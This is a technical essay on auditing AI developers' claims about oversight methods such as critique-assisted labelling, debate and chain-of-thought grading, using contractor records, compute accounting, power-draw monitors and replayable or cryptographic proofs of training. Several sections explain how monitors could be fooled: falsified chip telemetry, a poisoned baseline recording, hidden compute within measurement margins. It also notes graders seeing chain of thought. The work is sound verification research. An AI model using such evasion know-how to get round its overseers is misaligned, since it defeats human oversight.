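Human feedback costs money, so it leaves records outside the developer. Suppose a developer claims 200,000 critique-assisted labels, and in a trial each label takes about six minutes with a critique and three without. The work should have taken about 20,000 hours. If the contractor billed for 11,000, the hours would fit 20,000 labels with critiques and 180,000 without. The annotators might also have worked faster than the people in the trial, so the auditor would need the interface logs to tell which explanation is right.

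This check is less useful for small projects. One of Reflection's fortnightly rounds of 200 to 300 prompts, at one pair per prompt and six minutes per label, would take only 100 to 150 hours, which could easily go unnoticed in a larger contract.

Invoices don't show what annotators saw on screen, so the auditor should get the interface logs directly from the contractor and compare a sample with pay records to confirm that the annotators exist and were working on the days logged. A developer would then need the contractor's help to fabricate labels. That makes fabrication harder, but the contractor depends on the developer's business and may have passed the work to a subcontractor whose records it has never checked. The contractor could send the auditor timestamped hashes of its logs during the project, so that neither company could change them later without detection. If the developer employs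 its own annotators, the auditor loses most of the independence that a contractor's records provide.

Annotators can describe what they saw. The auditor should choose whom to interview from the pay records, because the developer could otherwise suggest only people who had worked on the compliant part of the project. The auditor should also ask "What was on your screen?" before mentioning critiques. Annotators who have worked on dozens of similar projects may still confuse them, and confidentiality agreements may discourage people from talking. Interviews are probably most useful for finding corner-cutting, such as a critique panel that nobody fixed after it stopped loading in the last month.

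### Labels written by machines

An annotator can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The developer might then claim in good faith to have used human feedback when much of it came from a model.

No study here measures how often this happens among annotators who work for large AI developers. The closest evidence comes from people who do small paid tasks online. One estimate made before 2025 was that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to summarise text. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific, another platform, used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

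Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a good rating was not enough to exclude people who used chatbots. Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used one, though, and they counted people who only asked a model to correct their grammar. Each of the five groups had about 50 people. The figures also describe written answers, whereas a preference label may be a single click, which is even easier to delegate and leaves no text to examine. But a contractor's trained medical annotators may behave quite differently from anonymous survey-takers.

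Measures to prevent AI use had mixed results. Nobody in the Prolific group that was asked not to use AI appeared to use it, but so few people did in the group that wasn't asked that the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers.

Researchers who collect such data often don't know how much of it is machine-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The share was 60% among those with over five years' experience, which suggests that others may have missed some. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had not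 asked them to avoid it.

### Signs of careless or fabricated labels

Speed is the simplest sign of whether an annotator read the material. If two responses and a critique come to 750 words, reading them at 250 words per minute takes three minutes, so an annotator who answers in 20 seconds hasn't read them all. But she may not have needed to if one response was blank or in the wrong language. A slow answer doesn't prove that she was careful either, because she may have left the page open and done something else. The auditor should look at each annotator's usual times on tasks of similar length and difficulty, not at the time spent on a single label.

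Agreement between annotators is harder to interpret. If two people each choose at random, they will agree on half of all pairs. If both choose the longer response 90% of the time without reading it, they will agree on at least 80%. Auditors therefore often use a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score near zero suggests that the labels reflect little shared judgment. A score near one may mean that the task was easy or that one model produced all the labels. The auditor can check which is more likely by having independent annotators label a sample of the same pairs and comparing their agreement with the original score.

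Low agreement can have innocent explanations too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference and form one on the spot, especially about values. They found that this inconsistency leaned systematically in a particular direction, so removing inconsistent annotators as careless can bias the data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that existing methods of checking annotation quality are hard to apply to preference data.

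Strict thresholds also exclude some honest people by chance. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants for the InstructGPT work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An applicant who would agree with the researchers on 78% of pairs in the long run has about a 30% chance of scoring below 75% on a test of 50 pairs.

Repeated wording in annotators' explanations can reveal that they copied text or used the same chatbot. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written answers, 32% cited strong similarity between workers' answers and 64% cited a style typical of AI. Velutharambath and colleagues consider leftover formatting marks a clearer sign than style. But annotators who learned from the same instructions may naturally use the same phrases, and people have started to adopt words that chatbots favour.

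Any such sign is more reliable when the problem is more common. Suppose a test flags 80% of machine-written labels and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 10% of 1,000 labels are machine-written, the test flags 80 of them along with 45 human labels, so over a third of the flagged labels are human. If 80% are machine-written, 10 of the 650 flagged labels are human. An auditor can use a test like this to decide which annotators' logs to read first, but it would be unfair to withhold someone's pay because of it.

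### Test items planted by an auditor

An auditor can also add tasks with known answers to the labelling queue and make them look just like the others. Contractors commonly use such tasks to find careless workers. If each task has two options and an annotator must get at least eight out of ten right, someone guessing at random has about a 5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 93% chance.

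These items catch people who guess but not people who use chatbots, because language models often answer such questions as well as people do. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding questions designed to detect AI. The web-browsing AI agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and declined to complete surveys meant for people. An auditor can't rely on this, because other agents, or the same agents with different instructions, might not do the same.

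To check a claim about critiques, the auditor needs items on which the critique makes a difference. Each could contain an error that few people notice unaided, together with a critique that points it out. Suppose that in a trial, annotators catch 30% of the errors without the critique and 70% with it. If annotators in the live queue catch 50%, the share who used the critique is roughly:

(50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 50%

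With 400 items, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 12 percentage points in either direction. The estimate also doesn't show whether half the screens lacked a critique or half the annotators ignored it, but the auditor can find out from the interface logs. The auditor should include some critiques that describe nonexistent errors, to find annotators who accept whatever the critique claims.

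If each planted item also contains a unique phrase, the auditor can later search the reward model's training data for that phrase to see whether the label survived review and filtering, and whether anyone changed it. The developer should then remove the items before training starts. In rounds as small as Reflection's, which are fortnightly, 400 planted items would outnumber the real ones, so the auditor would have to spread them over many months.

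The test only works if nobody who could treat the items differently knows which they are. The auditor could give the contractor a mixed batch and keep the list sealed until the labels come back. Alternatively, the auditor's own staff could join the project as ordinary annotators. If a random fifth of tasks lacked the promised critique, someone who completed 14 tasks would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one without it. Most developers would probably object to unknown annotators reading confidential material, so the contract would have to permit this arrangement in advance.

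### Feedback written by AI

When a model writes the feedback, the provenance record has to give the exact model version, the full prompt (including any scoring guide), and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. If the developer generated several verdicts and used the majority verdict, or the first one in the required format, the record should also include that selection rule and the rejected verdicts.

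If another company runs the model, its billing records can confirm roughly how many requests the developer made and when. A contractor's invoices can do much the same for human labels.

AI feedback is easier to check than human feedback in one important way: the developer can run the same judge again on the same input, whereas a human annotator can't forget a response she has already read. The rerun may give a different verdict by chance, as the earlier studies of model judges found, so the checker should compare many verdicts. A rerun may also be impossible if the developer deleted the judge or the company that ran it withdrew it. Even a successful rerun shows only that the judge would have given those verdicts, not that the developer used them in training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes cryptographic proofs that a model was fine-tuned on a declared dataset, but such a proof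 would still be valid if the labels in that dataset were fabricated.

### What the EU's training-data summaries disclose

Most of these records are private. The main public document about training data is a summary that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Developers must say whether they used AI-generated data, explicitly including AI feedback in reinforcement learning, and name the models that produced it if those models are on the market. Human-labelled data goes under "other sources", where the developer ticks a box and describes the data in its own words.

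Developers don't have to state in the template how much of each kind of data they used or what annotators saw. A developer that used critique-assisted feedback could probably report it as human-labelled data, because a person gives the rating and the AI-generated category covers training directly on another model's outputs. If a model judged debates, the developer would have to name that model but wouldn't have to mention the debates. The Commission left such details out to protect trade secrets, and it designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

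OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers human data in two sentences. It says that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of office work. An auditor would know to look for vendor invoices, but the summary doesn't name the vendors or say whether their staff compared responses.

The section on AI-generated data is more informative. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that produced data for Astra. OpenAI had already disclosed that some graders saw GPT-5.4 Thinking's chain of thought during training, so Astra may have learned from a model whose reasoning was affected. An outsider has good reason to ask which version of GPT-5.4 OpenAI used and whether Astra's training data included its reasoning, because the summary doesn't specify either.

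Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists types of models, such as "large language models", where the template asks for names, and adds that some of the data came from Anthropic's own unreleased models. It mentions preference data but not who provided the preferences, which might have come from paid annotators, users who clicked a feedback button, or other models. Under "other sources", it lists only printed texts that Anthropic had acquired. The system card for the earlier Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, is slightly more specific and mentions data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

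California also requires a summary of training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information from "human trainers and researchers" and synthetic data, again in general terms. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed lists of contents wouldn't fix this, because the important decisions concern how companies acquired, labelled and selected the data, and why.

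Companies were slow to publish the EU summaries. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and found none from the leading developers. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three work, has tracked compliance since. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August, days after enforcement began (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80, but another 46 models appeared to need a summary and didn't have one (AIAL, *GPAI Training Transparency*). The 46 included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both affected by Anthropic's chain-of-thought error.

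The lab graded Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5's C and D+. The small French developer Pleias got A+ for both, so a detailed summary is possible, though a company with fewer data sources and less fear of lawsuits may find it easier. A developer can get high marks without explaining its feedback. AIAL gave the section on synthetic and other data in OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 about 93 out of 100 for transparency, but under rules that don't require developers to describe how annotators worked.

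In late August, the European Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time, asking some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity and safety. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including companies that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission plans to check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, not whether they used particular content in training. It might therefore ask a developer to correct an incomplete answer about human feedback, but it probably wouldn't notice a complete but false one unless somebody compared the answer with the contractor's records.

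## Compute and workload records

A debate between models needs no annotators, so there may be no contractor's invoice to check. But the developer still has to pay for the computation, and a debate can use several times as much as an ordinary grader. An outsider can estimate how much computation the claimed method should have taken, then compare the estimate with records of how the developer used its chips.

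### What a debate costs

By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those it uses for that token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Each active parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations: 2N to process it and 4N to calculate how each parameter should change.

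Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 10^7 prompts, using a judge of the same size. In ordinary training, the model writes one 1,000-token answer to each prompt and the judge reads it. In debate, two copies of the model write a total of six 1,000-token turns for each prompt, and the judge reads about 7,000 tokens, including the question and the judge's instructions.

| | Ordinary training | Debate |
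|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per prompt | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens the judge reads per prompt | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Operations per prompt | 4 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Operations for all prompts | 4 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Debate therefore uses 6.5 times as many operations as ordinary training before any weight updates. Updating the weights adds 6 × 10^21 operations in ordinary training. In debate, it adds 3.6 × 10^22 if the model is trained on all six turns, which makes debate's total 6.2 times that of ordinary training. If the model is trained on only one turn, updating adds 6 × 10^21 and the total is 3.2 times as large.

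The example leaves out some of the computation. It doesn't count the judge's writing of a verdict or the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also doesn't count the debaters' reading of each other's turns. This adds 5,000 tokens per debate if the software saves its intermediate results, or 15,000 if each turn starts by rereading all the previous ones. In the second case, the total before weight updates rises to 5.6 × 10^22. Developers also usually make several attempts at each task, which multiplies both totals.

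A real debate may take much less compute. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens. If a critic reads a 1,000-token answer and writes one such critique without reasoning at length first, and the judge reads both, the compute used before weight updates is 1.7 times that of ordinary training. A smaller judge would reduce that ratio further. An outsider therefore can't estimate how much compute "debate" takes without knowing the number and length of the turns and the size of the judge.

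### Who controls the records

The most detailed records usually come from the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. Its records may be enough to find an honest mistake, but the developer runs the scheduler and could relabel or delete a job.

A developer that rents its chips also receives bills from a cloud provider, which keeps its own copies that the developer can't edit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry's standard billing unit is the chip-hour, one chip used for one hour. The bills are good evidence of how many chips the developer rented, but not of what the chips computed. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, and one that rents from several providers could show an auditor only some of its bills.

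If another company runs the judge, its bills may be more informative, because such companies usually charge by the token. In the example, the judge would read 70 billion tokens in debates but 10 billion in ordinary training.

The chips also produce telemetry, such as readings of their power draw, temperature and clock speed. However, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the operator's control collects these readings. The operator could use that software to invent readings, or to replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores whether delays in a chip's calculations and memory could reveal how heavily the chip is being used when nobody can trust its own counters.

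An auditor can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor to the power supply, but this requires access to the building and protection against tampering. The electricity company also has records that the developer doesn't control. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with computing power equal to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The electricity company would notice that much demand but couldn't tell from its size alone that the site was running AI. A developer could also generate its own power, which the electricity company wouldn't record.

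Internet traffic reveals even less. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but *How to Catch a GPU* explains that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network. Debates would probably stay there too if the developer itself ran both debaters and the judge.

### Reconciling declared and total use

Auditors could use these records to look for undeclared runs as well as missing debates. In compute accounting, the auditor subtracts the computation that the declared jobs needed from the total that the chips performed. If too little remains for a forbidden run, the developer can't have carried one out on those chips.

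The report by Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) both examine this idea in detail. Both are mainly about governments checking each other, so they assume a richer and more determined cheater than most companies would be. Scher and Thiergart expect many of the methods to work for domestic regulation too.

The simplest of the three approaches that Baker and colleagues describe is to count chip-hours:

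chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speed of an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, the debates in the example would take about 58,000 chip-hours before weight updates, and ordinary training would take about 9,000.

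But utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software. Suppose the developer did run the debates at 40%, but a cautious auditor assumes that a competent company would have reached 60%. The auditor would then account for only 39,000 of the 58,000 chip-hours. The other 19,000 would be enough for three more ordinary runs at the assumed speed, so an honest developer with slow software would look suspicious. If the auditor assumed a low utilization instead, a developer with fast software could use the spare chip-hours for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a high but achievable utilization and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it.

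Scher and Thiergart's second approach is to estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power draw. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. In their example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations might all be ordinary recomputation, or some might belong to a hidden job.

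Power use also gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations. The energy that one operation takes depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work, keeping the total within what the declared work alone might use. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than declared work.) Under the tightest restrictions they consider, which include letting the auditor re-run the declared work, the figure falls to 0.059.

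Even that margin is large compared with the compute an oversight method uses. For 1,000 A100s over four weeks, the margin is about 4.5 × 10^22 operations, more than all the debates in the example use, not counting weight updates. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, because a power meter can't confirm this. An auditor checking whether a developer held the debates it claims can't assume this.

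Even small undeclared jobs can matter. A model with 10^11 active parameters could write a million 1,000-token demonstrations with about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 450 chip-hours on A100s at 40% utilization. If that model's graders had seen its chain of thought, those demonstrations could pass guarded reasoning on to the released model. An auditor would be unlikely to notice 450 missing chip-hours in a large company's total. Baker and colleagues recommend sensors outside the chips mainly where a small undeclared share would not be a major concern.

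### Recognising workloads from outside

Their third approach is to classify the work from physical measurements, such as the pattern of power draw over time. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average and inference (running a trained model) uses 20%. These figures are hypothetical because companies generally keep the real ones private. An operator could make training look more like inference by slowing it to 20%. Training would then take twice as long or require twice as many chips. A government determined to break an agreement might accept that, but a company racing its competitors would probably be more reluctant.

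Workload classifiers have performed well in small experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. It also detected most attempts to disguise training as inference, though one kind of disguise was harder to detect until they added a rule for it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached similar accuracy across nine types of chip, but it used readings that the operator's software could falsify.

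Scher and Thiergart propose a method that might be harder to fool. Inspectors temporarily read the developer's code to confirm that it is running permitted work, and record the chips' power draw while it runs. Afterwards they monitor only the power draw and investigate any departure from the recorded pattern. To hide other work, the developer would have to imitate the power draw of a specific job, not just avoid looking like training.

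Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a monitor could detect hidden training from a GPU's supply current, using one H200 and a small model. The monitor learned only from recordings of the chip running inference or sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When the operator alternated between training and inference, it detected all 188 periods of training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

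The operator could sabotage the monitor during the initial recording. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in one of the hidden runs and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Testing the monitor on undisguised training didn't expose the problem, because the monitor still flagged almost all of it.

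It is less clear how well these methods would work on a whole data centre, where many jobs run at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses simulated power readings to study whether an outside meter could detect the regular rhythm of a large training run among smaller jobs. If a team stopped holding debates, each training step would become shorter and the rhythm might speed up, but shorter answers would have the same effect.

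For a claim about an oversight method, the bigger problem is that debate consists mostly of inference until the weights are updated, as do answering customers' questions and writing demonstrations. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to look almost the same from outside as one answering questions about cybersecurity. A model arguing with a copy of itself would probably look much like either. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements could reveal what data a developer used, and recommend analysing the code or re-running part of the work to find out.

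Restricting the chips' network connections has the same limitation. Scher and Thiergart consider separating chips into groups of about 128 with very slow links between them. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, they estimate that a conventional training run would send about 131 gigabytes per second out of each group, whereas inference would need only about 85 kilobytes per second of incoming text. Slow links could therefore prevent a large undeclared training run while allowing inference. However, an undeclared job could still generate demonstrations. Scher and Thiergart warn that generating data may eventually account for most of the cost of training.

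### What the totals can refute

Compute records are most useful when they show too little compute for the oversight the developer claims to have used. Even at 100% utilization, the debates in the example would take about 23,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 12,000 with faster 8-bit arithmetic. If the developer's complete records show only 10,000, it can't have held all the debates it described. The developer might reply that it used other chips, but it would then have a strong reason to produce the missing records.

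A high chip-hour total is much weaker evidence. A record of 58,000 chip-hours is consistent with full use of debate at 40% utilization, but also with ordinary training at 6% utilization, or at 40% with answers of 6,500 tokens instead of 1,000. The developer could also have used the chips to serve customers and labelled the work as debate. Or it could have run every debate and ignored the verdicts, so nominal use can take as many chip-hours as full use.

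Partial use falls between these cases. In the earlier example, a developer staged debates in 600,000 of 1,000,000 episodes. Under the assumptions here, that would take 34% less computation than full use, but uncertainty about utilization could easily hide the difference. The timing of the computation would reveal more than the total. Leaving out debates in just the final 50,000 episodes would reduce the total by only 4%, but the computation per episode would suddenly fall by 85%. An auditor with records for each training step might notice the drop and ask about it. The records are particularly useful for catching teams that skip debates to save time or money, because skipping them usually reduces the chip-hours used.

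The computation the method adds also has to exceed the normal variation in a developer's compute use. In the example, debate adds 2.2 × 10^22 operations before weight updates. If OpenAI's reinforcement learning involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research suggested, generating and training on them would take 8 × 10^24 operations for a model of the size assumed here, so the debates would add about 0.3%. A few failed experiments or slightly longer answers could easily add more. The extra computation would be much easier to detect if the developer used debate on most of the episodes that make up those ten trillion tokens. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's actual total, so they can't judge what variation is normal.

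Methods that use less compute barely change the total. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 200,000 critiques for human annotators, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. This takes 10^20 operations, or about 220 chip-hours on the same A100s. The annotators' hours would be much better evidence that the developer used the critiques.

A ban on chain-of-thought grading adds no computation, but breaking it adds some because the grader has to process more text. The increase may be tiny. Suppose the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the grader is as large as the model. If the grader saw the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes, as happened with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the total computation for generation, grading and weight updates would rise by about 0.3%. The length of each grader request would be a far better clue, because it would rise from 500 tokens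 to 5,500 in the affected episodes.

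## Replaying training steps and cryptographic proofs of training

Compute records can show how long a developer's chips were busy, but not whether the training the developer describes would have produced the released model. A checker can test this by repeating some of the training. The developer first commits to its code, the order of its data, its random seeds and a series of checkpoints. The checker then picks stretches of training at random, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer trained the model some other way, the two should differ.

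### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Researchers introduced this approach in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner hands over checkpoints, and a verifier re-runs the training between a few of them. The method was meant to catch only forgers who spent less computation than the original training took. Other researchers soon found ways to forge proofs under the early schemes.

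Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to prove exactly which data produced the model, even if it is willing to spend more computation on cheating than on training. Repeating the whole run would be the obvious test, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined. The verifier therefore re-runs only selected segments. The results never match perfectly, because chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier measures the error:

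error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ and W₁ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. An error of 0.01 means Ŵ and W₁ differ by about 1% of the distance the model moved during the segment. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed threshold.

Another proposed test takes little enough computation to run on every segment. A model temporarily fits examples it has just seen better than examples it hasn't. If the developer says a batch of text came just before checkpoint 12, this advantage should jump for that batch at checkpoint 12. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, it did so on average. The whole procedure can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. It also derives the random seed from the dataset, so that the developer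 can't choose starting weights or a data order to suit a false account.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their method is provably secure, and they expect it to miss lies about a few data points. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add that this kind of memorisation test can't reliably detect undeclared data. This is a serious weakness for negative claims, where the outsider needs to know that nothing else went into the model.

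### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed a system to let researchers trust each other's results without repeating expensive experiments. It checks a training run while it is happening. A program called the prover runs beside the training job and records every update. Each record contains short sketches of the model's parameters and hashes of the optimizer state, both from before and after the update, and a hash of the data. The prover signs each record with a single-use key and links the record to the previous one in a hash chain.

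The prover then uses the record and some secret material to generate a random number that determines whether to replay the update, for example with a 1% chance. The prover re-runs each selected update on the trainer's machines, using the program declared at the start, and compares the results. The trainer has already committed to the outcome by then. It also gets only one attempt per registered run, so it can't keep restarting until no false update is selected.

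Without repeating any training, the verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update started where the previous one ended, and makes sure that the prover replayed the right updates and that they passed. It then calculates the released model's sketch and looks for it in the chain.

To make a sketch, the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns, then hashes the result. In effect, it records a few weighted sums of the numbers in each row instead of the numbers themselves. If it records 20 sums for a row, then in exact arithmetic a cheat must alter at least 21 numbers in that row to leave every sum unchanged. During a replay the prover also compares one randomly chosen parameter directly, so a change that is spread widely is more likely to be caught.

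The formula used earlier for sampling episodes gives a 1 − 0.99^k chance of replaying at least one of k bad updates, which is about 10% for 10 bad updates and 95% for 300. Replay at this rate would therefore probably miss a brief departure from the declared training but catch a sustained one.

The formula assumes that replaying a bad update always exposes it. In Liu and Sharma's experiments with altered training data, detection rates matched the formula's predictions almost exactly, but they prove a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a dishonest developer altered 1,000 of a model's 2 billion parameters without changing the sketch or the optimizer state. A replay would expose the change only if the one parameter it compared was among the 1,000, a chance of one in two million. The researchers tried to construct such hidden changes in a 100-million-parameter model, and the sketch detected every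 attempt they report.

They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, using at most two chips. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These overheads are small enough to be practical, but Beam is about 250 times larger than that model, and its developer trained it on far more chips.

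The threat model lets the trainer control the training script, data, memory and storage, and even collude with most of the prover. But the system relies on a small attestation program, which runs inside the prover and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter this program, copy its code for use elsewhere or imitate its behaviour. Their proofs assume that the program has strong cryptographic protection, but the version they built relies mainly on scrambling its code. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a convincing false record, and it failed. They did not commission a professional security audit and don't claim that the program is exhaustively secure. A large AI company would have skilled engineers, months to work and physical control of the machines, so outsiders should trust this program less than any other part of the system.

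Liu and Sharma also make no claim about the starting weights, so that people can use the system for fine-tuning, and they expect the verifier to inspect those weights. Inspection would be difficult if the concern were that the starting model had already learned to write guarded reasoning.

### Replaying on different chips

Liu and Sharma's replays take place on the machines that did the training. An independent checker may have different chips, which can give slightly different answers because chips add numbers in different orders and round after each operation. In a common number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Because of these differences, two runs of the same training can gradually diverge even if the developer is honest.

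*OVIG* measures this drift in advance by re-running honest training on several types of chip and recording how much the gradients differ. (A gradient indicates how changing each parameter would affect the model's error.) It sets limits at three times the differences observed. After the developer has committed to its checkpoints, a committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals and rejects any that exceed the limits. In tests on language and image models, this detected every shortcut the researchers tried, including leaving out a tenth of each batch. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them could not change the predictions it targeted.

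In a modelled run of a million steps, the added computation was 14.3% when the committee checked 5% of the intervals. The run trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step would reduce storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes.

However, longer intervals make it easier to miss a single lapse. The committee opens 25 of the modelled run's 500 intervals, so if 300 bad steps all fall within one interval, it has only a 5% chance of opening that interval. Replaying individual steps at a 1% rate would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad step. A team that briefly stopped holding debates would produce this kind of cluster, so the checker should choose intervals much shorter than the lapses it wants to find.

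Limits measured on one kind of training may also be wrong for another. In the worst case the researchers report, limits set using one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a different dataset. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a committee that opened 25 honest intervals would have a 24% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

OVIG requires the developer to show the committee its data and checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement is that every update followed correctly from the committed data and weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for an entire run. An outsider can check the certificate quickly,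 but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation because the proof must cover the arithmetic in each step.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers call the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma say it takes under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. Later systems handled larger models by proving only the training of an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the rest of the model stays fixed. One of them, VeriLoRA, needs about 250 seconds to prove a step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one machine would take about 29 days to prove a run of 10,000 steps.

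Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds for adapters, and that checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. At that proving speed, 10,000 steps done one after another would take two to four days. The paper includes long, unrelated passages about Wi-Fi sensing, so its figures need independent confirmation.

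Trusted hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. A chip runs the code in a protected area and signs a statement identifying that code. The computation is otherwise almost normal, but the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The OVIG paper notes that AI programs running in such protected areas can still be vulnerable to attack. Akgül and colleagues propose using trusted hardware to control access to data and settings, and cryptographic proofs to verify the calculations.

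| Approach | Extra cost | What the checker sees | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Hashes, sketches, and the starting and final models | 2.02 billion parameters |
| *OVIG* | 14.3% more computation in a modelled run | The program, data and selected checkpoints | 4-billion-parameter model, mostly with 25 million parameters trained |
| VeriLoRA | About 250 seconds per step | A proof that keeps secret inputs hidden | Adapters for a 13-billion-parameter model |
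| Akgül and colleagues | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The declared settings and a proof, but not the data | Adapters |
| Trusted hardware | Low compared with proofs | A signed statement of which code ran | In principle, whatever the chips can run |

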